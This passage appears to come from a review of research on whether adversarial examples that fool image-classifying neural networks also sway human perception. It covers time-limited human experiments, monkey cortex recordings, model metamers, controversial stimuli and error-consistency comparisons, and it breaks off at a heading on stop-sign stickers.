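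The 0.6% and 64.6% figures are both accurate. They differ because choosing between two numbers is much easier than writing down an unknown phrase. A researcher who ran only the transcription test would wrongly conclude that the clips mean nothing to people. In the preprint, Lepori and Firestone warn that insensitive tests underestimate the overlap between people and machines. In the journal version, they say such tests can mislead in either direction. They add that people consistently preferring a different label from the network's would be stronger evidence of a difference than people failing to name the image. The images that fooled at least nine networks come close to meeting this condition, since people preferred the rival labels.

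The speech study supports a point about method more than a claim about shared mistakes. Sphinx correctly transcribes a message that somebody put in the clips, so a listener who understands the message is agreeing with a correct answer, whereas someone who guesses "power drill" for the altered orange has identified the machine's wrong answer.

### Anticipating an error and making it

People who guessed how a network had misread a digit could see the correct answer but had to choose a different one. When the image showed a 4, for example, the researchers did not let them answer "4". Similarly, a mathematics teacher can often predict that a pupil will add the tops and bottoms of 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5, without being fooled into giving that answer.

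A correct guess shows that something visible in the image suggests the network's label more than the alternatives. This is evidence against the strongest version of the alien view, that networks respond only to patterns people cannot perceive. But the person and the network may have used different features. Someone might choose "volcano" because of an orange curve, while the network responded to a faint texture elsewhere.

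A correct guess also doesn't show that the feature affects what people normally see. The "What is this?" experiment comes closest to testing that, because participants didn't have to think about a machine. But they had to choose a label, and the fooling images had no correct one, so people who said that a golden blob looked most like a bagel hadn't mistaken it for a bagel.

To find out whether people share a network's error, researchers need to ask people what an ordinary picture shows and check whether an adversarial change makes the network's wrong answer more common. Failing to guess the machine's answer would not settle this, since a pattern could sway people even if they could not identify it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, describe experiments in which even subtle changes affected people's own judgements.

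## Experiments on whether the same changes sway people

Soon after the panda paper, Goodfellow argued that adversarial examples do not transfer to people. A few years later, he and a group at Google tested the idea. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once, then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes affected people's answers too.

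Elsayed and colleagues counted a hurried answer as wrong if it differed from the unaltered photograph's label. They kept the changes small enough that someone with plenty of time would usually still give that label.

### Altered photographs at a glance

Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten frames of high-contrast noise, and pressed one of two buttons to choose a category. People make mistakes at this speed even on ordinary pictures, so a slight influence can show up in their accuracy. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which makes it more like the ten networks, whose signals travel only forward.

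To make the changes more likely to affect people too, the researchers put each picture through a filter before it reached the networks. The filter blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the common limit of 8, so people could see the added texture.

Visible texture might cause errors simply by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that the amount of texture stayed the same but no longer lined up with the picture. They tested the images on two networks that had not been used to design the perturbations. The aligned perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the categories and the condition, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

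Most participants also did worse with the aligned perturbations, as the table shows.

| Categories | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Much the same team reported this experiment again five years later in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They estimate that the aligned perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones.

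Another condition tested whether the perturbation pushed people towards a particular answer. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane that the attack had altered to look like a dog to the networks, and had to call it a cat or a dog. A perturbation that only made the picture harder to recognise would favour neither answer. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the attacker's category more than half the time, though the changes were slightly larger in this condition, at 40 steps. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

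### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues saw weaknesses in the first experiment because its perturbations were larger than those that usually fool networks and might have covered up details that distinguish a cat from a dog. When 50 new participants had unlimited time, they still got 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

In the new experiments, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The attack changed each input value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three versions:

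- Both pictures came from, say, a photograph of a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. Participants chose the more cat-like picture.
- The photograph showed something else. One perturbation pushed networks towards "cat", and the other was its mirror image.
- One perturbation pushed networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

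In the first version, people might have chosen whichever cat looked sharper, and in the second, whichever picture looked more distorted. Neither habit can explain a bias in the third, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question they were asked.

In all three versions, people favoured the answer the networks predicted. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the bias was about 4 percentage points in the first version and 6 in the other two, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. At the smallest size in the cat-or-truck version, people chose the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

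A further experiment compared images made with two kinds of neural network. Convolutional networks build up a description of an image from small neighbouring regions, whereas self-attention networks can compare distant parts directly. People tended to judge the images made with self-attention networks as more like the target category. The perturbations in these images followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of the edges.

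### Why a shifted choice is not a misperception

According to Google DeepMind (2024), participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to identify single altered images, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. Someone can therefore pick the "more cat-like" of two omelette images slightly more often than chance without seeing a cat in either.

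A simple model shows how a perturbation can sway comparisons between pictures but almost never change what a person calls one. Suppose that each look at a picture gives a person evidence for "cat", and that the amount varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An ordinary photograph of an omelette gives, on average, 5 units less than the person needs to call it a cat. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.07 units. A person comparing the altered omelette with an unaltered one would then pick the altered one as more cat-like about 52% of the time. But the chance that the person would call it a cat would rise only from about 3 in 10 million to 4 in 10 million.

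A forced choice can detect any difference in evidence, however small, if enough people make enough choices, but it can't show how close anyone is to changing their mind about what the picture contains. The aeroplane condition has the same limitation, since people who pressed "dog" had no button for "aeroplane". When people judged cats and dogs in a hurry, their errors were closer to real mistakes because the correct answer was available, but they had seen the picture for only 63 milliseconds.

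The bias counts against the idea that people are completely blind to what networks respond to, but it is less clear what the people were responding to. Goh's analysis of the randomly labelled images showed that an attack can nudge robust features as well as non-robust ones. A person who relied entirely on ears and outlines might therefore be swayed a little by a perturbation that also sharpened some outlines. The finding about edges fits this explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues propose instead that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

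### Robust networks as guides to human vision

The effects are much larger when the network that designs the changes has had adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network. They showed the altered photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, without noise afterwards, and asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal.

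The researchers used pictures with 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, and limited the straight-line length of each perturbation to 30. Two ordinary photographs in the collection are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 hardly affects what people report. Perturbations from the ordinary network also had little effect. With perturbations from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

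The results barely changed when people saw the pictures for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had almost no effect. The robust network's changes evidently involved image features that matter to human perception.

Gaziv and colleagues call these small changes "wormholes" because each leads from one perceived category to a very different one nearby. A perturbation of length 30 is still large enough either to move every input value by about 20 of the 255 steps or to replace about 5% of the picture with a piece of another typical photograph.

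Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations were even longer, at nearly 49 by the same measure, yet people with enough time usually still saw the original object. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether people will still see the same thing in a picture, because the direction of the change matters so much. If a change made using a robust network puts a turtle's features over a dog, people who answer "turtle" may be describing the new picture correctly, in which case neither they nor a network that gives the same answer has been fooled.

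### Whether the correct label survives the attack

This problem also affects the standard tests of networks, which assume that an attack within the limit leaves the correct label unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption on the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. Under the standard attacks, with the usual limit of 8/255, the network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team tried to classify those pictures, first with the perturbations and then without.

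The participants classified about 64% of the altered pictures correctly on average, some 25% below their accuracy on the originals. If they had also been right about the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately studied how robust accuracy improves with larger networks and more training data, and they used their formulas to predict that this accuracy would also level off at about 90%.

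The team judged 727 of the altered pictures "invalid", meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and the AI model GPT-4) answered correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest did not clearly show anything. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

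The evidence for an exact figure is weak because it comes from only three raters, all from the team that built the network. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels square, and the raters made some mistakes on the originals. The researchers point out that the attack targeted the network, so the results don't measure how people would do against an attack designed for them. But the pictures that deceived both people and the network show that a limit of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the category, at least in very small pictures.

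Some of the leading network's remaining errors therefore don't show that it differs from people, because its answer matches theirs and the benchmark's label is out of date. Correcting for this would matter much less for an ordinary network, because the perturbations that fool it usually look like meaningless noise.

### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

A perturbation could affect the brain without affecting what anyone reports. To look for such effects, researchers have recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, placed electrodes there and designed perturbations to change the activity at 21 recording sites.

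They could not compute a gradient through the monkey's brain, so they used a network as a stand-in. Each day they showed the monkey ordinary and altered photographs, recorded the responses, and retrained the network to predict them. They then used the network to design the next day's perturbations. After six days, they measured how far each site's response could be moved, relative to how much it normally varied from photograph to photograph.

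The responses of units in an ordinary network changed about ten times as much as those of the monkey's sites, but the sites' responses changed slightly more than those of units in two adversarially trained networks. Even perturbations of length 1 had a measurable effect, though people asked whether two pictures were identical detected perturbations of this size only 51% of the time, when chance was 50%. With perturbations of length 10, photographs from a site's least preferred category made it fire at an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for its most preferred category.

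Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that vision seems robust when it depends on such sensitive neurons. They suggested that either the monkey's recognition is less robust than people think, or some later process corrects the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox if the brain represents an object's category across a large population of neurons, because an attack on one neuron then need not change what the animal sees. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the monkey misidentified anything, so their results don't show whether the attacks changed its perception.

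*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) later extended this control from single sites to groups. The researchers recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys and designed nearly imperceptible image changes that strongly raised activity at chosen sites while leaving the others mostly unaffected. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second, depending on the photograph, reached an average of 514.

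The researchers did not test the monkeys' perception either. They suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same percept, which would explain how a picture can look unchanged while the neurons respond so differently. If so, a perturbation can strongly disturb the visual system without fooling the animal.

The kind of network also matters in these experiments. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared how well networks could predict and control the activity of neurons. A conference abstract on this work, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, reports that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one predicted responses to natural photographs almost equally well but differed dramatically in their ability to control the neurons. It describes only the adversarially trained network's images as changing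 the firing precisely. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) says that a wider evaluation by Prince's group confirmed that good prediction does not guarantee control.

Adversarially trained networks don't resemble the monkey brain more closely on every measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared networks and monkeys' visual cortex by how strongly each picture favoured one category over another. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys' visual cortex, slightly lower than other networks did, but 0.69 with one another. They may be better guides to the effects of small changes to a photograph without organising whole categories in a more brain-like way.

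### Are optical illusions adversarial examples for people?

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that nobody knows of a true adversarial example for people, and that no familiar optical illusion is one. They reject the common defense of networks that optical illusions fool people too.

Illusions are not adversarial examples under the definition that requires a small change to an ordinary input. Most illusions make people misjudge a length, a shade or a position in a drawing designed for the purpose. An adversarial attack can start from almost any photograph that the network classifies correctly and make it name a different object. No known illusion offers a method for making any picture of a dog look like an ostrich to people through barely visible changes.

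Under Goodfellow's broader definition, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake, many illusions would count as adversarial examples, so the disagreement is partly about how to define the term. The comparison between people and machines depends on whether both make the same mistakes for the same reasons, and researchers can test that by giving illusions to networks.

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) at York University in Toronto studied an illusion of position. After someone watches movement in one direction for a while, a stationary object can seem slightly displaced. Their paper, *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, found that activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex shifted in a similar way to people's reports of where the object was. The artificial networks the researchers tested, including some designed for video,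 located the object accurately, but earlier frames hardly affected their estimates. When they applied the changes measured in the monkeys to the networks, the networks' estimates shifted too.

The illusion fools people but not the networks, the reverse of the panda example. Unlike the panda photograph, though, the picture of the object has not been changed. People misjudge it because of what they saw just before. This shows that brains adjust to recent experience in a way these networks do not, but it is not evidence that a small change to a photograph can mislead people.

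Other illusions do affect networks. In a separate York study, Jaykishan Patel, Alban Flachot and Richard Murray trained a network to work out how light or dark surfaces really are under varying illumination. Although it had never trained on illusions, the network, like people, often judged identical grey patches to be different when one seemed to be in shadow, according to York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*. When the researchers trained the same system to clean up blurry or distorted pictures instead, the effect disappeared.

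This suggests that the illusion is a by-product of solving a particular problem. A system that discounts shadows will usually judge surfaces correctly, but it will be wrong when a picture only imitates a shadow. People and networks can therefore make the same mistake when they perform the same task. The result supports the overlap view for lightness, but it doesn't show that people and networks who respond alike to a visible shadow will also respond alike to a faint pattern of pixels.

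### How much of the difference is due to access

Attacks on networks use gradients, which nobody can compute for a human brain. The best attacks on people so far were developed against networks, so they might miss weaknesses specific to human vision.

Asking people how they see altered pictures is a poor substitute for computing a gradient to find which changes would sway them. Distinguishing a 52% preference from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 choices. At that rate, testing each of the 196,608 input values in a 256-by-256-pixel picture separately would take nearly 500 million choices. Even that would be far too few, because changing one value would have much less effect than the whole perturbation that produced the 52% preference. A more efficient search could test many values together, but people's answers would still be noisy, and their vision would adapt as they looked.

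The monkey recordings show how much access to the neurons matters. Between the second and sixth days of Guo and colleagues' experiment, as the stand-in network learned from more recordings, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. The neurons could be more sensitive still. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues ran a simulation with artificial neurons from their own network in place of the monkey's, so the only obstacle was learning from recorded responses how those neurons were connected to the network. Even with as many pictures as ImageNet provides, the perturbations were only a fifth as precise as predicted.

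Unequal access can't explain the whole difference, though. Veerabadran and colleagues used other networks to design the attack in their cat-or-truck test, so neither the people nor the test network was at a special disadvantage. At the smallest perturbation size, the test network still followed the attack far more often than people did. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made a similar comparison with a robust network that wasn't used to design the perturbations, and people needed changes about twice as large to be disrupted as much.

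But even these comparisons favour people, because a second network usually resembles the attacked one much more than a brain does. It has learned from similar photographs and may have the same design. Yet Nakkiran's adversarial examples that were only bugs hardly ever worked even on a separately trained network. That network would have seemed robust if tested with those images alone, although an attack on its own weights would have fooled it.

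Elsayed and colleagues left open whether signals between and within the stages of vision make people with unlimited time more robust, or whether such people have weaknesses of their own that attacks on networks do not reach. Later experiments have found changes that alter what people see, but mostly by making the picture look like something else. Nobody has yet found a barely visible change that leaves people confidently wrong about an ordinary photograph after they have looked at it properly. A fair search would require the kind of access to a brain that researchers have to a network, and nobody has had that.

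## Images built to make networks and people disagree

Changing about 20 pixels in a handwritten 3 can make people read it as a 5, yet some networks still classify it as a 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use this example to argue that, to see as people do, a network must both resist small perturbations and change its answer when people would change theirs.

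### Changes that networks ignore

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that networks react too much to changes that don't matter for the task and too little to many that do. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the first fault. In the reverse case, an image is changed so that people see a different category, but the network's output stays the same.

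Tramèr and colleagues built images of the reverse kind from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied as few of the differing pixels as it could. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that limited the size of the change. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images in which the program had changed only a few pixels. The success rate was 88% for images altered by hand when the researcher could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

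Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the images that people now saw as a different digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the ordinary network matched people's new answer on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained at that same limit matched it on none. Across a series of networks, those trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same trade-off in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

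One network was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of the test digits under any pixel changes within a limit of 0.4. Its labels matched people's on only 12% of the handmade images. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when the changes make people see a different digit.

Such a network can still score well on the standard test because MNIST contains few awkward digits. One pattern it can rely on is the number of bright pixels. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 barely affect it, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Tramèr and colleagues, who give this example, call such patterns "overly robust" features, the opposite of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. Shifting and rotating the training digits made networks rely on these patterns less,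 though robust networks still did worse than the ordinary one.

Photographs raise the same problem. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by a straight-line distance of 19, yet random speckle of the same size is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, but one that doesn't may react to the speckle. This doesn't yet matter much for large photographs, because current networks don't resist changes anywhere near that size.

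### Model metamers

In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. For example, a screen can imitate pure yellow light by mixing red and green. Similarly, a model metamer is an artificial input that a network processes almost exactly as it processes a particular natural input. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that classify images or spoken words, then tested whether people could recognise them.

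To make one, they gave a network a photograph and recorded the activity A of every unit in one layer. They then took an image of random noise and used the gradient to change it, over 24,000 steps, so as to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ is the layer's activity for the changed noise. Each layer in these networks receives its input only from earlier ones. Once the activity matches at the chosen layer, it therefore matches at every later layer too, and the network gives the same answer. The layers before the chosen one can still respond differently. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the photograph's label.

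If a network discards only what people also discard, people should still be able to name the object in a metamer. Feather and colleagues tested this with 400 photographs from 16 categories. Participants saw either a photograph or one of its metamers for 0.3 seconds, then some noise, and picked a category. Metamers from the early layers of ten ordinary networks looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell in later layers. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy on metamers from those layers was close to the 6% expected from guessing.

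People's recognition fell in the same way when the metamers came from networks trained without labels or from networks trained to rely less on texture. In the experiments with sound, people picked the spoken word from 793 possibilities, and they again did badly on metamers from late layers.

People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks more often than those from ordinary ones. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and forcing an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth helped less. But people still found late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks harder to recognise than photographs. The scores also overstate how closely the networks match people, because someone choosing from only 16 categories can often guess right about a badly distorted picture.

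When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, those networks tended to fail on the same sets as people did. The researchers concluded that each network misses some differences that people and other networks detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. Its search switched between networks every few steps so that each metamer had to work for all of them, and the resulting images were easier to recognise.

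People might have quirks too, but nobody can check this by making metamers for a particular person, because the method needs a gradient through that person's brain. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system need not have quirks, since fairly simple changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that human brains lack them.

The metamer test can also miss differences. A system that passed every image along unchanged would score perfectly, since its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for differences by searching for the most unusual image that still largely preserved a network's response for one category, such as "cup", rather than the responses of a whole layer. Their search could only use pictures from a generator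 trained on natural images, so even the ordinary network's results did not look like static.

Twenty-five people sorted these pictures into 12 categories. As with metamers, they recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures more often than the ordinary one's. This advantage was largest when the search changed the pixels as much as possible. When the search instead changed the activity of a deep layer as much as possible, the adversarially trained network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. The researchers found no such decline for networks trained with a cap on the change to each pixel value, but they tested those pictures only on other networks, not on people. Adversarial training evidently brings networks closer to people for some kinds of change more than for others.

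### Photographs that dissolve into noise

Metamers start as noise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from photographs and destroyed them while preserving the network's answer. Where the usual attack caps the size of the change and tries to alter the answer, this one requires

‖x′ − x‖ > e and f(x′) = y.

At each step, the program changes the picture x′ to raise the network's confidence in the correct label y. If the picture is still too close to the original, the program moves it farther away.

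On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network still gave every picture its correct label, with nearly 100% confidence, after changes of length 16 had turned the objects into coloured noise. That length is about nine times that of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy kept its answers just as reliably, so its resistance to small changes did not protect it from this failure.

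Borji relied mainly on stand-ins for human viewers. One was a second network that the attack had not targeted, which still labelled 48.5% of the pictures correctly at length 16. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures, 37% at length 8 and 8% at length 16, where they usually answered "cannot tell". The last figure is one correct answer out of only 12, but it suggests that the second network is a poor substitute for a person.

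The pilot also included pictures with random noise of the same length, and at length 16 people recognised only 5% of those. A change this large ruins a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in any direction, so people's failure is not surprising. The network's success is also less impressive than it looks, because the attacker knew the correct label and kept adding whatever the network associates with it. The result is much like a fooling image whose label happens to be true.

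### Controversial stimuli

All these tests require someone to decide how people's answer relates to the original photograph. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) avoided this in *Controversial stimuli*. A controversial stimulus is an input built to make two networks confidently give different answers. If one network labels it a 7 and the other a 3, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the correct answer is. The researchers then asked people what they saw.

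To build an image that network A calls a 7 and network B calls a 3, the program starts from random noise and uses the gradient to raise the score

min { pA(7), 1 − pA(3), pB(3), 1 − pB(7) },

where pA(7) is the probability that A gives to a 7 being present. Suppose A gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.02 to the 3, while B gives 0.90 to the 3 and 0.05 to the 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, so the score is 0.90. Taking the minimum means that one network's certainty can't make up for the other's doubt. Golan and colleagues used images that scored at least 0.75.

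They built 720 such images for nine digit classifiers. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, and could say that none was. Most classifiers learn only to tell categories apart. When both networks were of this kind, the images were mostly meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. A generative classifier predicted people's ratings best. It learns what images of each category look like, then calculates which category would most probably have produced the picture.

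A second experiment tested seven networks and 60 people on CIFAR-10 photographs. A network that combined the two approaches predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks, but its lead over them was not reliable on the controversial images alone. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. The results give some support to using generative classifiers to make machine vision more human-like, but the purely generative network came last in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

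### Four robust networks and 60 people

Images built to make two robust networks disagree had often been unrecognisable to people. Such images reveal little about the boundary a network learns between lions and retrievers, because classifiers learn to separate categories, not to reject meaningless pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore built controversial stimuli that contain object-like forms. Golan was also on the team.

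The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with high robust accuracy, compared in pairs. To create images, a program adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, rather than adjusting pixels. In each round it tried 22 settings, kept those that made the two classifiers disagree most, and made new variations on them, for up to 500 rounds. The disagreements were between eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. There were six pairs of classifiers and 56 ways to assign a different label to each classifier in a pair. Keeping the three most controversial images for each combination gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

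Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit, and every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each network's answer matched a person's on the images built to involve that network. Robust accuracy is measured for changes of up to 4/255.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
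|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

These figures had to average 50%, so that average is not evidence that people were guessing. Two networks label each image differently, and a person who picks one of the two labels agrees with exactly one network. Each judgement therefore adds one match and one mismatch to the networks' totals. Since each network is used for half of the images, the four percentages must add up to 200, and they do.

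No network stands out. If one of the four had the same boundaries as people, it would have won the large majority of its contests. Reznik and colleagues tested this by generating simulated human answers from each network's predictions in turn, with a realistic amount of variation between people. The network used to generate the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%.

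People's answers were consistent enough to reveal whether one network predicted them better than the others. The majority choice of the nine other people who saw an image predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found that the networks stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed, and on answers that people called certain. But the same arithmetic applies to any subset of the judgements, so these checks again show only that no network did better than the others.

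A score that takes confidence into account avoids this constraint, because two networks can disagree with different degrees of confidence. On a scale where 0 means no relation, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, so both tended to be slightly more confident when people agreed with them. The other two networks were not reliably above 0. Other people's answers scored about 0.74.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. They had no part in making or selecting the images, so nothing forced their average agreement with people to be 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any network was 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were on average only a little over half as far above chance as people were.

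This comparison shows that the networks differ from people more than people differ from one another. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures.

The gap of 14 percentage points would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the program searched for pictures on which robust networks disagree. The other 17 networks had training similar to that of the four it used. Nobody searched for pictures that divide people. All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people.

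### Whether errors fall on the same images

A simpler test is to make ordinary pictures harder to see, for example by blurring them or adding noise, and check whether people and networks fail on the same ones. It doesn't require searching for images they disagree on. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using an existing dataset in which people and many networks had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories.

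Two observers who are right most of the time will often be right together by luck. If each is correct on 80% of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, which makes 68% in all. Error consistency measures agreement beyond this level:

(observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck).

Two observers who were both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures would score (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. A second measure, misclassification agreement, is how often they gave the same wrong answer on the pictures that both got wrong.

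Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy, to compare blur with noise at equal difficulty. They set aside the most severe distortions, where people were guessing and their errors no longer had much in common. On the rest, no network's errors resembled people's as closely as people's errors resembled one another's. Networks trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, came closest overall.

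Among the other networks, the convolutional ones matched people's errors better than vision transformers, a type of self-attention network, when the distortion was moderate. When it was severe, the transformers matched people's errors better, and the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero for blur and for noise. Under moderate distortion, the transformers were often at least as accurate as the other networks, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a network's errors more like people's.

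With moderate distortions, several networks gave the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as another person did. Xu and colleagues suggest that some distorted pictures contain a "false lead" that misleads both people and machines. The human data are limited, with only four people for each distortion at each strength, but the networks' shortfall appeared across many kinds of distortion. Nobody designed these pictures to fool a particular network, so the shortfall can't be due to a program that searches for a network's weak points.

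### Would curing adversarial examples make machine perception human?

Adversarial training has made networks more like people in some ways. People recognise more of the metamers made from adversarially trained networks, and perturbations made with these networks change what people see. Robustness itself may not be the cause, because researchers haven't found that the most robust networks are also the most human-like. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found no reliable link between how robust they were and how well people recognised their metamers. They also tested two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well, and people recognised one version's metamers much more easily than the other's. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 networks and did not find that those with higher robust accuracy agreed more closely with people. Their sample was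 small and the networks were rather similar, so they could have missed a weak link.

The standard goal of robustness also doesn't cover images far from any photograph. If each of an image's 150,528 input values can change by at most 4/255, the whole image can move a distance of at most about 6, while two ordinary photographs are roughly 130 apart. A network could meet this goal perfectly and still classify all images farther from photographs in ways that no person would. Those images include metamers made from noise and most of what an image generator can produce.

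The digit that changed from a 3 to a 5 shows that raising the limit does not solve the problem. A measure of distance would help if it placed any two pictures that people put in the same category closer together than any two they put in different categories. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as building a classifier that always gives people's answers, because anyone who had the measure could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest picture with a known label.

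A network with no adversarial examples of any size would, by definition, give the same answer as people whenever people have one. But nobody could train such a network using a fixed limit on pixel changes, because that would require knowing in advance which changes matter to people.

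## Failures of current systems in driving, Go, language and vision

Most of the images described so far came from a deliberate search for a network's mistakes. AI systems on roads and in everyday use also fail on inputs that nobody designed to fool them. Only these accidental failures show how often a weakness matters, because a deliberate search proves just that the weakness exists.

Suppose a system answers wrongly on one input in a million. A test of 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including one of those inputs, so the system will probably get a perfect score. An attacker who can try millions of variations may still find a failure every time, even though failures are rare. A perfect score on random inputs therefore doesn't show that the system is safe from attack.

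### Stickers on a stop sign

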